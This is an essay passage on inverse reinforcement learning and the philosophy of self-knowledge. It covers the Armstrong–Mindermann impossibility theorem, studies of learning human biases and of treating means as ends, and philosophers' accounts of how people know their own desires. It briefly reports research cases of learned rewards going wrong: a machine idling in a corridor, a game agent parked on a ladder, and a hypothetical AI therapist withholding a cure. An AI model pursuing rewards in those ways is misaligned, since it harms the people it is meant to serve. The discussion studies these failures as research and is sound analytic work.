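Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces Pam's actual policy. Under this planner, her behaviour is compatible with her wanting coffee, tea or anything else.

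Three very simple pairs are compatible with anything Pam might do:

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Pam does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do everything she does |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Pam does, 0 for anything else | She does the opposite of what she wants every time |
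| Indifferent: does what Pam does, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | She doesn't want anything |

A machine that can't choose among the compatible pairs can do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the damage by regret, the shortfall from the best course of action. They apply a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017), who proved that whatever a machine does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst regret possible. For example, if a machine must bring Pam either coffee or tea and can't rule out any reward function, it can do no better than toss a coin, which halves the worst-case loss.

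### Why simplicity doesn't help

The planners in the table seem contrived, and the usual way to reject contrived explanations is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. To apply it, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

Running the planner in any compatible pair on its reward function produces Pam's policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But we can build each pair in the table from the policy by adding a line or two of code, such as "give 1 to whatever the policy does" and "take the action with the highest reward". These absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

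A sensible explanation of Pam's behaviour is probably longer, because it has to include where she goes wrong and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full explanation has to give the size of this bias and account for why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

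We also cannot simply read this information off the policy, because people who see the same behaviour disagree about which parts are mistakes. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

Even if a sensible explanation of Pam's behaviour were the simplest of all, another would be almost as simple. It reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner reverse the signs back before choosing. This predicts exactly the same behaviour but implies that Pam wants the opposite of what we thought she wanted. Two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program, so we can't use simplicity to decide which explanation is right.

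This mirror-image argument seems to be the strongest part of the case. Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, but they acknowledge that this is a conjecture. Complexity also depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is one character long. They call such languages unreasonable and exclude them, but researchers have not agreed on what makes a language reasonable.

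In a note on Armstrong's informal blog version of the argument, the AI researcher Rohin Shah says that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He says it doesn't clearly extend to the complexity penalties that machine-learning researchers use in practice, though he thinks it suggests that they would fail too. Armstrong and Mindermann did try some other measures, and they sketch a proof that taking the program's running time into account makes no difference.

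### Why more observation doesn't help

We couldn't tell from Pam's three coffees whether she likes coffee, or likes tea and has a negative $\beta$. The theorem shows that we couldn't tell even from everything she could ever do. If each possible action has the same probability under both explanations, each new observation multiplies the probabilities of the two explanations by the same number, so their ratio stays at its prior value.

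Watching Pam in a second environment does not help either. Her policy already includes what she does when the kitchen is locked, and every compatible pair matches that policy. Two environments helped earlier only because we assumed that she pursued the same rewards competently in both.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice playing poker against Bob with a full house. Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants him to win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same call, so looking inside her head might be more useful than observing her behaviour.

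If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we might find that it estimates her chances from the cards, which would suggest that she wants the money. If it estimates them from Bob's manner and has her call when she expects to lose, she probably wants Bob. But this works only if we can tell which part of her brain stands for "chance of winning". In practice we would probably just watch how she plays when she already knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that interpreting people this way already assumes a great deal about how human beings work.

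Sometimes even knowing an agent's complete procedure doesn't tell us what it wants. Armstrong's post describes an agent whose workings we know fully. It keeps pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then it presses another. We still can't tell whether the switch stops it from pressing the button it wants, frees it to press the one it wanted all along, or changes what it enjoys. The same problem arises in real life when someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. A machine that watches her may conclude that she really likes the product.

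### What a normative assumption adds

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs a *normative assumption*, one about which behaviour counts as success and which as error. They see this as an instance of David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. Here Pam's behaviour is the "is" and her reward function is the "ought".

IRL researchers had been making such assumptions all along. A prior that allows only positive values of $\beta$ assumes that people tend to choose what they like. Evans and colleagues' planner allows for temptation, so a visit to the doughnut shop can count as a lapse. Both assumptions rule out some pairs, or make them less probable, before any data come in.

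It is unclear how many such assumptions a machine would need. One commenter on Armstrong's post thought a few obvious ones would do. That morning the commenter had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich, when it could have caused a nasty stomach wound. This one choice seemed enough to rule out the theory that people want the opposite of what they do. Armstrong replied that such examples do rule out many reward functions, but a huge number remain. Supplying enough examples to leave only the right one would amount to writing it out by hand.

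They didn't reach agreement. The commenter seems right that absurd explanations are easy to rule out, since everyone accepts that people prefer sandwiches to stab wounds. But this is itself a normative assumption, so the example isn't an objection to the theorem. It also doesn't help with explanations that reasonable people disagree about, such as whether Pam's third coffee of the day is a pleasure or a bad habit.

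### Learning people's mistakes from data

If we don't know what mistakes people make, we could try to learn them from data together with the rewards. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They describe a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The obvious explanation is that she underestimated the work. But a machine that wrongly attributes her behaviour to a weakness for short-term rewards might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

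Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner and trained it on the choices of simulated people who moved around small grids in search of rewards. Some gave in to temptation, some looked only a few steps ahead, and others were too confident or too cautious about the risk of slipping. Because the people were simulated, the researchers knew their true rewards and could check the results.

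Shah and colleagues knew about the impossibility theorem, so they added assumptions. In both versions of their method, they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough, because a person who always seeks rewards and one who always avoids them can still look identical. In one version, they therefore gave the network some tasks in which the person's rewards were known. Rawat and Rust mention a real case of this kind. A tennis player who is serving presumably wants to win the game, so researchers can take the reward as known and work out what the player believes about different serves. In the other version, Shah and colleagues assumed that people are close to rational, and trained the network to plan perfectly before training it on any human choices.

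They measured success by how much true reward a perfect planner would collect if it acted on the inferred rewards. These are the averages over 12 types of simulated person, as percentages of the most that anyone could collect:

| Method | Reward collected |
|---|---|
| Assume that people always choose the best action | 67% |
| Assume that people follow the Boltzmann rule | 80% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
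| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a rational planner | 86% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 3% |

Learning which mistakes people make worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but only when the method started from a normative assumption. Without one, it recovered almost nothing, as we would expect from the theorem.

Shah and colleagues still called their findings mixed, because neural networks were poor planners. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, an exact planning method collected 98 per cent of the reward, while the learned planners collected between 86 and 89 per cent. They concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning. That seems too pessimistic, since the exact method collected only 9 per cent when the person followed the Boltzmann rule, and averaged 72 per cent across all 12 types of person. The study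 used small networks from 2019 and simulated people, so its results are weak evidence of what a larger system could learn from real people.

### Mistaking a means for an end

A machine can also misunderstand a sensible person if it is wrong about what her choices depend on. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the first case the assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream. If Alice eats vegetables for her health, then health is a *terminal* goal, something she wants for its own sake, and eating vegetables is an *instrumental* goal, a means to it.

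Reinforcement learning has a similar distinction between the reward of a situation and its value, which also includes the reward the person can expect later as a result. People often choose by value, so a machine that takes their choices as evidence of reward alone will mistakenly attribute some of the reward to situations that are only a means to it.

One might expect this to be harmless, or even useful, because the machine gets credit for making progress. Marklund and colleagues use a small example to show that it can be disastrous. Suppose a machine moves between three places:

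- In the waiting room it earns nothing. Each time it tries to leave, it has a 1 per cent chance of getting out into the corridor.
- The corridor costs 1 point per step. The machine can stay there or move on to the goal.
- The goal is worth 100 points, and the machine then goes straight back to the waiting room.

The best plan is to keep moving. A full circuit takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it gives the corridor 5 points instead of −1, because the corridor leads to the goal. Under this function, a full circuit earns about 1.03 points per step, compared with 5 for standing in the corridor. The machine therefore stays in the corridor forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible.

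Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens however little value is mixed into the reward, as long as the goal is worth enough and the machine can return to it only rarely. They also show how a common method of reward learning can cause this mixing. People compare short pieces of behaviour, and the method assumes that they prefer the piece with more reward. If they also judge each piece by what they expect to follow, and the pieces are only one step long, the method learns value instead of reward, even with unlimited data.

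Potential shaping also adds reward for getting closer to a goal, but it subtracts that reward when the person leaves. That is why the 6 points for Pam's walk to the kitchen did no harm while the door was open. The learned reward in the corridor is never subtracted, so the machine can collect it repeatedly.

A similar problem has occurred in a video game. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues used learned rewards to train a program to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high when the program climbed the ladder, so it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem in more serious settings. They imagine an AI therapist that keeps giving a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder the same easy exercises, because it gets no more reward once the patient is cured. But they concede that their exact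 definition of mixing is probably too strict for real cases, and leave a more general theorem to future work.

### Why friends succeed

Jim seems no more able than a machine to work out what Pam wants from her behaviour alone, yet he usually has a fair idea. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their theorem applies to people too. They infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

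The blog post *Humans interpreting humans* develops this answer. If somebody turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face, he is probably angry with you. A drunk person is worse than usual at carrying out long-term plans. Nearly everyone would agree with these statements, including the people they describe. According to the post, this is because evolution gave people much the same mental equipment for judging one another, and because they also judge others with the equipment they use to judge themselves. Jim can therefore ask himself what he would want if he got up at eleven and headed for the kitchen.

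This explains why people agree with one another, but it doesn't prove that they are right, because people with the same mental equipment can make the same errors. The post adds a normative assumption that one person's model of another is informative about what the other really wants. That seems reasonable, and it gives a machine a human model to copy.

People's shared ways of interpreting behaviour also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests that people read one another well mainly because they spend their time with people like themselves. Jim should find Pam easier to read than most people, because they work in the same office and drink from the same two pots.

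Jim's task is also easier than the one some researchers have in mind for machines, because he only wants to know whether to put the kettle on. In his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a plan in which a system observes what its user says and does, infers her preferences and then tries to improve the world according to those preferences. The "easy" version of the problem assumes unlimited computing power and unlimited data about human behaviour.

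Christiano argues that this version is still hard because the data don't include a model of people's errors. With unlimited data, a machine could predict everything a person would do, and so imitate her perfectly. But it is supposed to do better than she does, which requires identifying her mistakes, and a perfect prediction of her behaviour would include them without marking them as mistakes.

### When prediction is enough

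One reply is that for many purposes we don't need to know which explanation is true, as long as the one we use predicts well. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with physics. Suppose somebody claims that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish this theory from ordinary relativity, so an engineer would get the same answers from either.

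The reply is right about many uses of IRL. A self-driving car needs to predict whether the driver ahead will change lanes, but not whether she will regret it. Rawat and Rust point out that even some questions about new circumstances have the same answer under every reward function that fits the observed behaviour.

Two explanations of a person's behaviour can predict the same actions but call for different help. Suppose Pam drinks five coffees a day. She may be drinking as much as she wants, or she may want to drink less and sleep better but be unable to get going in the morning without coffee. Each explanation includes a planner, which is an account of how her wants lead to her actions. We can choose the two planners so that both explanations predict the same behaviour, including how she would react if the coffee ran out. A helpful machine would keep her supplied with coffee on the first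 explanation and help her cut down on the second. Trying one kind of help and watching her response wouldn't show the machine which explanation is right, because both predict the same response.

A commenter on the same post extends this argument to heroin. Someone who tried it would probably be happy at first and behave as if she wanted more. A machine could conclude that people want heroin and that their failure to try it is a mistake. This explanation can predict people's behaviour as well as the ordinary one. We reject it because of a normative assumption that addiction distorts what people want and avoiding heroin doesn't.

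Shah and colleagues' experiment shows that a method can predict behaviour well without learning what a person wants. The researchers also rearranged the walls of the grid and tested how well each method predicted a simulated person's moves. When that person was perfectly rational, the method that started without a rational planner predicted best, getting 72 per cent of the moves right, but the rewards it inferred were practically worthless. The exact planning method predicted only 26 per cent of the moves, partly because several moves were often equally good. Yet a machine acting on the rewards that method inferred would have collected 98 per cent of what the person wanted.

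## How people know their own desires

Someone who has watched everything Pam does can still be wrong about what she wants, because he has to assume which of her actions are mistakes. He could ask her, but how much her answer adds depends on how she reached it, which philosophers explain in very different ways. She may have used evidence he could have collected too, or evidence only she has. Or she may have had no answer until he asked, and then made up her mind.

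### Watching oneself

Gilbert Ryle thought that people learn about their own minds in much the same way as they learn about other people's. According to *Davidson on Self-Knowledge*, Donald Davidson took Ryle to mean that we are merely better placed than others to observe ourselves. On this reading, Pam would know more than Jim about her desire for coffee because she has been present every time she drank it.

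This theory needs no special faculty for self-knowledge, since Pam uses the same observation and reasoning on herself that Jim uses on her. It works best for people who surprise themselves. *Knowing One's Own Desires* (Webber, 2016) takes an example from Sartre's novel *The Age of Reason*. Other people think Daniel is sentimental, largely because of how he treats his cats. To prove them wrong, he resolves to drown the cats in the Seine. At the water's edge he finds he can't do it, and so learns how much he wants to go on caring for them. Anyone who knew his plan and saw him turn back could have reached the same conclusion.

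But people don't discover most of their desires this way. Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, points out that nobody has to see her own hand reaching for a glass to know that she wants a drink. Davidson complained that Ryle denies the difference between knowing oneself and knowing others instead of explaining it.

If Ryle were right that people learn their own desires by observing their behaviour, an observer would lack only data. With enough footage of Pam, he could know her desires as well as she does. But Pam would also face the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem raises for the observer, which is that any reward function fits a person's behaviour when paired with some planner. She could conclude that she likes coffee only by assuming that she is reasonably good at getting what she likes.

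### An inner detector

John Locke wrote in 1689 that we perceive the workings of our own minds in something like the way we perceive external things, and that this could fairly be called "internal Sense". In modern versions of the theory, such as that of the philosopher David Armstrong (not the Armstrong of the theorem), the brain contains a kind of scanner that detects mental states and produces beliefs about them. The scanner detects Jim's desire for tea, and he comes to believe that he wants tea.

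This easily explains why Jim can know what he wants before he moves, and why he can't learn what Pam wants in the same way, because his scanner isn't connected to her brain. Only the person herself has her scanner's output as evidence. If the scanner is a physical mechanism, though, somebody might one day detect the same states with instruments.

The main objection is that a mechanism for detecting one's own mental states could break. Byrne imagines someone who works out what she believes by reasoning but relies on an internal scanner to know her sensations. If the scanner failed, she would still flinch and scratch like everyone else, but if asked whether her shin itched, she would have to say that it probably did, because she had just noticed herself scratching it. There seem to be no such people, so Byrne concludes that the abilities to know one's beliefs, sensations and desires all draw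 on the same basic capacity.

The argument works best against theories on which people detect some of their mental states with a scanner and work out others by reasoning. A defender could reply that a single scanner detects them all. A fault in that scanner should then produce people who think normally but can learn about their own states only as an outside observer would, and it would be just as odd that nobody had met one. Byrne gives no clinical evidence that such people don't exist, so the objection is only as strong as the impression that they don't.

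### Looking at the option

Byrne's own account starts from a remark by Gareth Evans about belief. If somebody asks you whether you think there will be a third world war, you don't examine yourself. You think about the state of the world, just as you would if the question were whether there *will* be a war. Byrne turns this into a rule:

> If *p*, believe that you believe that *p*.

Concluding that someone believes a claim because it is true would be a very unreliable rule for learning about other people. The Philadelphia Phillies were once called the Quakers, but that is no reason to think that Pam believes it. The rule almost never fails when people apply it to themselves. Jim can start from "the Phillies were once the Quakers" only if he believes it, so his conclusion that he believes it must be true, even if he is wrong about the team's history.

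Several philosophers have claimed that, although we can find out whether we believe something by asking whether it is true, we can't find out whether we want something by asking a similar question about the world. Byrne disagrees. When his companion asks whether he wants to go to the sushi bar across town or the Indian restaurant across the street, he thinks about the food, the décor and the journey, not about his state of mind.

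The obvious rule would be to conclude that you want whatever is best. But that rule misses the sushi, which Byrne also wants although he prefers the Indian restaurant. It also credits him with wanting to go to the dreary dinner that he accepts only as the least bad option. He therefore settles on this, where φ stands for any action:

> If φing is a desirable option, believe that you want to φ.

"Desirable" has its dictionary sense of pleasant, excellent and so on, and the option has to be desirable on the whole, not just in some respect.

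Unlike the belief rule, this rule can lead to false conclusions. The man on the sofa knows that a bike ride is desirable but doesn't want one. Byrne replies that such cases are unusual, because people mostly want the things they consider desirable. Only the person's own opinion of what is desirable counts. Walking the three miles to work tomorrow might be desirable for Pam, because there will be a traffic jam and she will be promoted for her foresight in walking, but she knows nothing about this and wants to drive.

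The man on the sofa also doesn't *think* he wants a bike ride, so Byrne has to explain why the man doesn't follow the rule. Byrne adds the exception that people don't draw the conclusion if they intend to do something incompatible with the option and regard that alternative as neither desirable nor better overall. The man knows that he intends to stay where he is and sees nothing good about staying, and nothing would stop him from cycling if he wanted to.

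Some critics suspect that the rule is circular, because a person might have to know that she wants something before she can call it desirable. Byrne replies with an example of deliberation in which he considers joining a discussion of the mind-body problem in the department lounge. He wonders whether the others would applaud his remarks or whether he would embarrass himself by committing some terrible fallacy. He doesn't wonder whether he wants to join in, and if he did, the answer wouldn't count in favour of joining.

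### Valuing without wanting

In *Knowing Our Desires*, Lauren Ashwell argues that two kinds of case are a problem for any theory that derives knowledge of desire from judgements of value. Someone may judge that exercise is valuable and know that she doesn't want to do any. She may also know that she wants another drink while judging that it would be a bad idea.

The rule might handle the drink if an option only had to be good in some way, since the drink would be pleasant. Ashwell replies that this lower standard makes the exercise problem much worse, because nearly every option is good in some way. Burning the family photographs would keep her warm on a cold night, but she knows that she has no desire to burn them.

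Ashwell was criticising an earlier version of Byrne's view. The rule above blocks the case of the photographs, since burning them isn't desirable on the whole. But this higher standard is harder for a drink that she considers a bad idea to meet. Exercise also remains a problem if she finds the sofa comfortable, because Byrne's exception covers a man who sees nothing good about staying put. Byrne says his exception is only one of the things that can block the rule, so another may fit her, but he doesn't provide it.

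Ashwell thinks the trouble comes from how people acquire beliefs about value. Her doctor, her friends and the *New York Times* have all told her that exercise is valuable. She believes them, but exercise still doesn't attract her. The drink looks attractive, although she has good reasons not to trust its appearance. So perhaps people work out what they want from how valuable things look to them, and not from their judgements of value. A chocolate cake looks tasty in much the same way that it looks brown.

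This handles both cases better, but Ashwell doesn't think it is a complete account either. Research by Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson suggests that liking something and feeling motivated to get it depend on different physical systems. A person could therefore find something delightful to think about but feel no urge to pursue it, and she would presumably know that she felt none.

Ashwell's other evidence comes from young children. At about two and a half, they understand that different people want different things, but they usually don't contrast their own beliefs with other people's until after three. If they saw a cake's desirability as a fact about the cake, like its colour, they should assume that everybody wants it. Ashwell concludes that to know what we want, we have to notice an inner push or pull, which means keeping some attention on ourselves as well as on the cake.

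Webber, drawing on Sartre, defends a version of the appearance theory that seems to avoid these problems. On his view, desires affect how the world appears to us. If you want to get to work on time, the alarm clock sounds like a demand to get out of bed, and if you are thirsty, a glass of water looks inviting. To find out what you want, you turn your attention from the thing to the way it strikes you. Someone running for a tram can notice that the tram looks like something to be caught.

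The alarm clock example is a good answer to the point about liking, because nobody likes the sound, yet it moves people to act. Children are also less of a problem, because a child who attends to how the cake strikes her has no reason to assume that it strikes everyone else the same way. But attending to how things strike us is close to monitoring ourselves, so Webber and Ashwell may not disagree much.

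If Byrne is right, the person has no private evidence about the sushi bar, since anyone can find out about the fish and the taxi fare. The observer lacks only her verdict on these facts, which he may be able to infer from other things she says and does. If the appearance theory is right, he also lacks some of her evidence, because only she is directly aware of how the sushi bar strikes her. He might guess from her behaviour that it appeals to her, or she could tell him.

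### Knowledge without a method

Sydney Shoemaker held that a rational person who has the concept of desire doesn't need any method for finding out what she wants. For such a person, part of wanting something is knowing that she wants it. Lawlor quotes Shoemaker's test, in which a rational woman who wants a glass of water will normally say yes to "Shall I give you a glass of water?" If she also understands what wanting is, she will say yes to "Do you want one?" whenever she would say yes to the offer.

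This seems right for wanting water and for wanting a headache to stop. The person who has the desire knows about it without using evidence, because in a rational person the desire brings the knowledge with it. The observer lacks her desire, not any evidence she relies on. He can still make the offer and hear what she says.

Lawlor objects that being rational may not be enough to answer the offer. If someone who could grant it asked a woman, "Shall I give you another child?", she might be entirely rational and have no idea what to say. Shoemaker had doubts earlier. A person asked to name some of her beliefs can name some things that are true, but he could find no similar method for desires.

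Davidson approached the matter from the listener's side. He asked why we presume that people are right when they tell us about their own attitudes, and he took belief as his main case. Suppose Jim says to Pam, "Wagner died happy." The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Jim and Pam both know that Jim holds this sentence true.
2. Anyone who knows that, and who knows what Jim means by the sentence, knows which belief he has expressed.
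3. We have to presume that Jim knows what he means. We don't have to presume it of Pam, who must work out his meaning from evidence.
4. So we have to presume that Jim knows what he believes, but not that Pam does.

The argument depends almost entirely on its third step. Many commentators take Davidson's reason for this step to be that Jim can always state his meaning correctly by repeating his words, as when he says that by "Wagner died happy" he means that Wagner died happy. *Davidson on Self-Knowledge* rejects this reading because someone who speaks no Spanish can truly say that by "Está lloviendo" she means *está lloviendo*, and still not know that she is talking about rain.

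On the reading the paper defends, Davidson's reason is that people could not otherwise understand one another. If speakers were usually wrong about what they meant, their words would have no definite meaning and a listener would have nothing to interpret. But Davidson said explicitly that a speaker's authority is fallible and that other people's evidence can sometimes overturn it.

Ludwig (1994), in *First-Person Knowledge and Authority*, thinks the argument needs several unstated assumptions. For instance, a person might accept on trust that a Latin sentence is true, learn later what it means, and never put the two together. She would then hold the sentence true and know its meaning without believing what it says.

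His more serious objection is that even a sound version might show only why listeners should give special weight to what Jim says about his own mind. It wouldn't explain the main thing, which is why Jim is better placed than they are to know his mind, and how he can know it without consulting his behaviour. Airline passengers can reasonably presume that the pilot is right about the plane's altitude without knowing how an altimeter works.

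Davidson's argument has a further gap when applied to desires. If Pam holds "I want coffee" true and knows what she means by it, his steps show that she *believes* she wants coffee, but not that she wants it. Ludwig points out that Davidson assumes that once we have explained a speaker's authority about her beliefs, we will be able to explain her authority about her other attitudes.

Davidson thought that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about what a speaker means and believes, so he didn't credit the speaker with any secret evidence. But the interpreter must first presume that she mostly knows what she means. He can't get this presumption from observing her, because he needs it to make sense of what he observes. The presumption is rather like the normative assumption in reward learning.

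### Katherine and the second child

Lawlor's own account is about desires that take some effort to discover. In one example, Katherine is watching her son sleep in his crib when she hears the words "have another" in her head and is startled. She can't tell whether they are an instruction, a question or the answer to something she has been considering without noticing. She realises that she has been thinking about a second child on and off, and she would like to know whether she wants one.

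Katherine begins to notice that when she puts away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of how a newborn feels in her arms. When an acquaintance says she is pregnant, Katherine feels something that could be envy. She tries saying to herself, "I think I want another," to see whether she accepts the thought or resists it.

If it doesn't settle, she may deliberately go over the same scenes more closely. She may then notice that every child she imagines is just like the son she already has, and wish she could freeze him at his present age. This suggests that she wants to have this son all over again more than she wants a second child.

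According to Lawlor, Katherine is looking for the causes of what goes on in her mind. She asks why she keeps having these images, not which images it would be reasonable for her to have, and infers the desire that best explains both the images and her feelings about them. If she decides that her feeling about her acquaintance's pregnancy wasn't envy, the rest of the explanation becomes less convincing.

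She can't be certain that she has got it right, but Lawlor describes two good signs. The desire should explain why she has imagined these scenes so often, and accepting it should change what she imagines next. If she does want another child, she may start to feel hope or excitement and wonder how they might manage it, and the voice by the crib may stop.

A feeling of relief is weaker evidence. Some people can't bear not knowing what they want, so they cling to the first answer they think of and try to live by it. People also try out a desire before they are sure of it, as Katherine does if she decides not to give the baby clothes to charity yet. So being able to live with an answer for a while doesn't show that it is correct.

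Katherine's desire can produce mental pictures and snatches of speech that seem like messages from one part of her to another. Lawlor suggests an explanation that involves no sender, though she calls it speculative. A person's attention is limited, and many needs and attitudes compete for it. A desire that causes vivid, coherent images is more likely to get attention, and so more likely to lead to plans that satisfy it.

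Many philosophers object that people simply know what they want, without inferring it. Lawlor agrees that this is how it feels with thirst or flu, but she thinks that quick inferences often go unnoticed. Someone who says that she just knows she wants to go for a run may have inferred this from a restlessness in her legs and a mental picture of the path. Afterwards, the restlessness and the picture feel like part of the desire, and she no longer thinks of them as evidence for it. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test on simple desires, since the theory predicts that people often won't notice the inference. Katherine's case is more persuasive because she can report the steps.

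Only Katherine experiences her daydreams, but if she described them to a friend, the friend could reason as she does and look for the desire that best explained them. The friend might notice before she did that they were all about the same little boy. So Katherine's statement that she wants another child and her description of what she has been imagining are separate pieces of information, because she could describe the images correctly and still be wrong about the desire behind them.

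Inner evidence also needs interpreting. A woman might keep picturing a newborn because she wants one, because she dreads having one, or because her sister has just had one. Lawlor accepts that Katherine relies on general principles about how images relate to desires. Katherine has more evidence than an observer who sees only her behaviour, but she still needs assumptions to interpret it.

The AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell take a similar view of what they call values. They hold that people don't start out knowing their own values and learn about them from felt reward, meaning the satisfaction or displeasure that comes with an experience. Felt reward is evidence about a person's values in roughly the way that sights and sounds are evidence about her surroundings. For example, someone trying an unfamiliar dish may not know whether it is the kind of thing she enjoys, and her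 reaction to the first mouthful gives her some evidence.

In machine learning terms, the rewards a person feels are data from which she estimates her reward function, not the function itself. Her estimate can be wrong, as a machine's can. The theory is most convincing where imagination is a poor guide. For example, Katherine might learn more from a weekend looking after a friend's baby than from months of daydreaming.

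Not every pleasant feeling is good evidence of what a person wants. Most people would discount the rush from heroin, but that requires a normative assumption about which rewards are misleading, which can't be derived from the rewards themselves. Ashwell's point about liking also applies, since a person may enjoy something she has no urge to pursue.

As with Katherine's images, an observer doesn't have the evidence itself, which here is the taste of the food. He sees only the face the person makes at the first mouthful.

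### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran thinks descriptions of this kind leave out the most important thing about knowing one's own mind. A person who is asked whether she is afraid of losing her job normally considers whether unemployment is something to be afraid of, and if asked whether she wants something, she considers whether it is worth wanting. She forms the desire or renews her commitment to it by reaching an answer, and she knows about it because she has just made up her mind.

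Moran allows that people can learn about their desires from evidence. Lawlor gives the example of a woman who accepts her therapist's word that she wants revenge. If the woman sees no reason to take revenge, she knows about the desire much as she might know about somebody else's. Moran says she is estranged from it, and that her knowledge of it, however accurate, isn't ordinary self-knowledge. He would say the same of Katherine if she inferred a desire from her daydreams and saw no point in it.

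His theory is about desires that depend on reasons, such as wanting to change jobs. That desire rests on beliefs about the present job and the prospects elsewhere, so if the person learned that every other job was worse, we would normally expect her to stop wanting to move. He doesn't claim that people reason their way to every desire, since hunger and exhaustion just come over them.

Webber replies that desires often don't follow judgements about what is good. A man may decide it would be better to cycle to work and still want to drive. He may know that watching old films all day would be a poor use of his time and want to do it anyway. Moran himself concedes that an activity can be appealing precisely because it is disgusting. In these cases, a person who answered "Do I want this?" by asking whether it was good would often get the wrong answer.

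Moran could say that the question is whether the option is *attractive* to the person. But Webber points out that to answer it, she must already know a good deal about her desires. To decide whether a new job attracts her, she has to know how much she minds her present commute and whether she enjoys spending the day with her colleagues. She can't have learned all this just by observing herself, because then anyone with the same observations could deliberate on her behalf. People can also misread such evidence, as Daniel did, even though he had plenty of it about himself and his cats.

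Lawlor adds that Moran conflates two questions, what to want and what one does want. A woman can want something and decide that it isn't the thing to do, or pursue a goal for years and then realise that she doesn't want it. If she asks whether she keeps thinking about a second child because she wants one or because everybody expects her to have one, reflecting on the merits of having one won't answer her question.

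These objections seem decisive against Moran's theory as an account of all or even most of our desires. They don't rule out the more modest claim that people settle some desires by deciding, which Byrne accepts. He may have had no desire to go to the Indian restaurant until his companion asked him about dinner. Lawlor quotes the philosopher Aurel Kolnai on someone who is invited to visit a city and considers whether to make the visit one of her purposes. Kolnai thought our purposes depend largely on the occasions and suggestions that happen to come our way.

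When Daniel wanted to keep his cats, or Katherine wanted her son's infancy back, the desire already existed, and better evidence could in principle have revealed it. The traveller, by contrast, has no desire to visit the city or to stay away before the invitation arrives, so even a complete record of her past actions and daydreams wouldn't reveal one. A machine that calculates probabilities for a list of reward functions is built on the assumption that one of them is already true of her, but no function that ranks the visit is true of her yet.

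The observer may still be able to predict what she will decide. If she has accepted every such invitation for ten years, he will probably be right. But she can't settle the matter by consulting his forecast. She still has to consider whether the trip is worth making. No amount of information about her would give him the power to make it true that she wants to go.

People can usually form an intention by deciding, but an old desire may persist. Webber discusses Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved never to gamble again but finds, standing in front of a casino, that he still wants to. Daniel's attachment to the cats also survived his decision about them. Someone who knew only about the gambler's resolution would misjudge what he wanted, while his past alone might not reveal that he had tried to change.

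It isn't always clear which sort of case a person is in. Katherine feels that there is a fact about whether she wants another child and that she needs to discover it. A philosopher on Moran's side could reply that she has no such desire until she makes up her mind. Lawlor thinks this misdescribes the experience of searching. The feeling that there must be an answer doesn't prove that there is one, but Katherine's realisation that she has been imagining her own son all along does look like a discovery. She may know that she misses his infancy and still have to decide whether to want a second child, and that step is harder to describe as a discovery.

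A woman who is unsure whether she wants another child may have a desire she hasn't discovered, or she may not have decided yet. An observer would have trouble telling which, because in either case she would hesitate, change the subject and keep the baby clothes. More evidence might reveal her desire in the first case, but in the second she doesn't have one yet.

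## How accurate self-reports and friends' guesses are

Psychologists have tested how often people are right about their own minds, and sometimes whether other people do better. They can't check "I want coffee" against the desire itself, only against what the person does or what else she says. They have therefore mostly tested statements about related things, such as why she chose the coffee, how much she will enjoy it, or whether she will buy one tomorrow. People are good at some of these and bad at others, so a single figure for the accuracy of self-reports would mean very little.

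### What a person wants now

The best-known attack on self-knowledge in psychology is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices and judgements. But they accepted that a person knows what she is paying attention to and what she is sensing. They added that almost all psychologists and philosophers would credit her with knowing more than any observer about her emotions, evaluations and plans. They assumed this without testing it.

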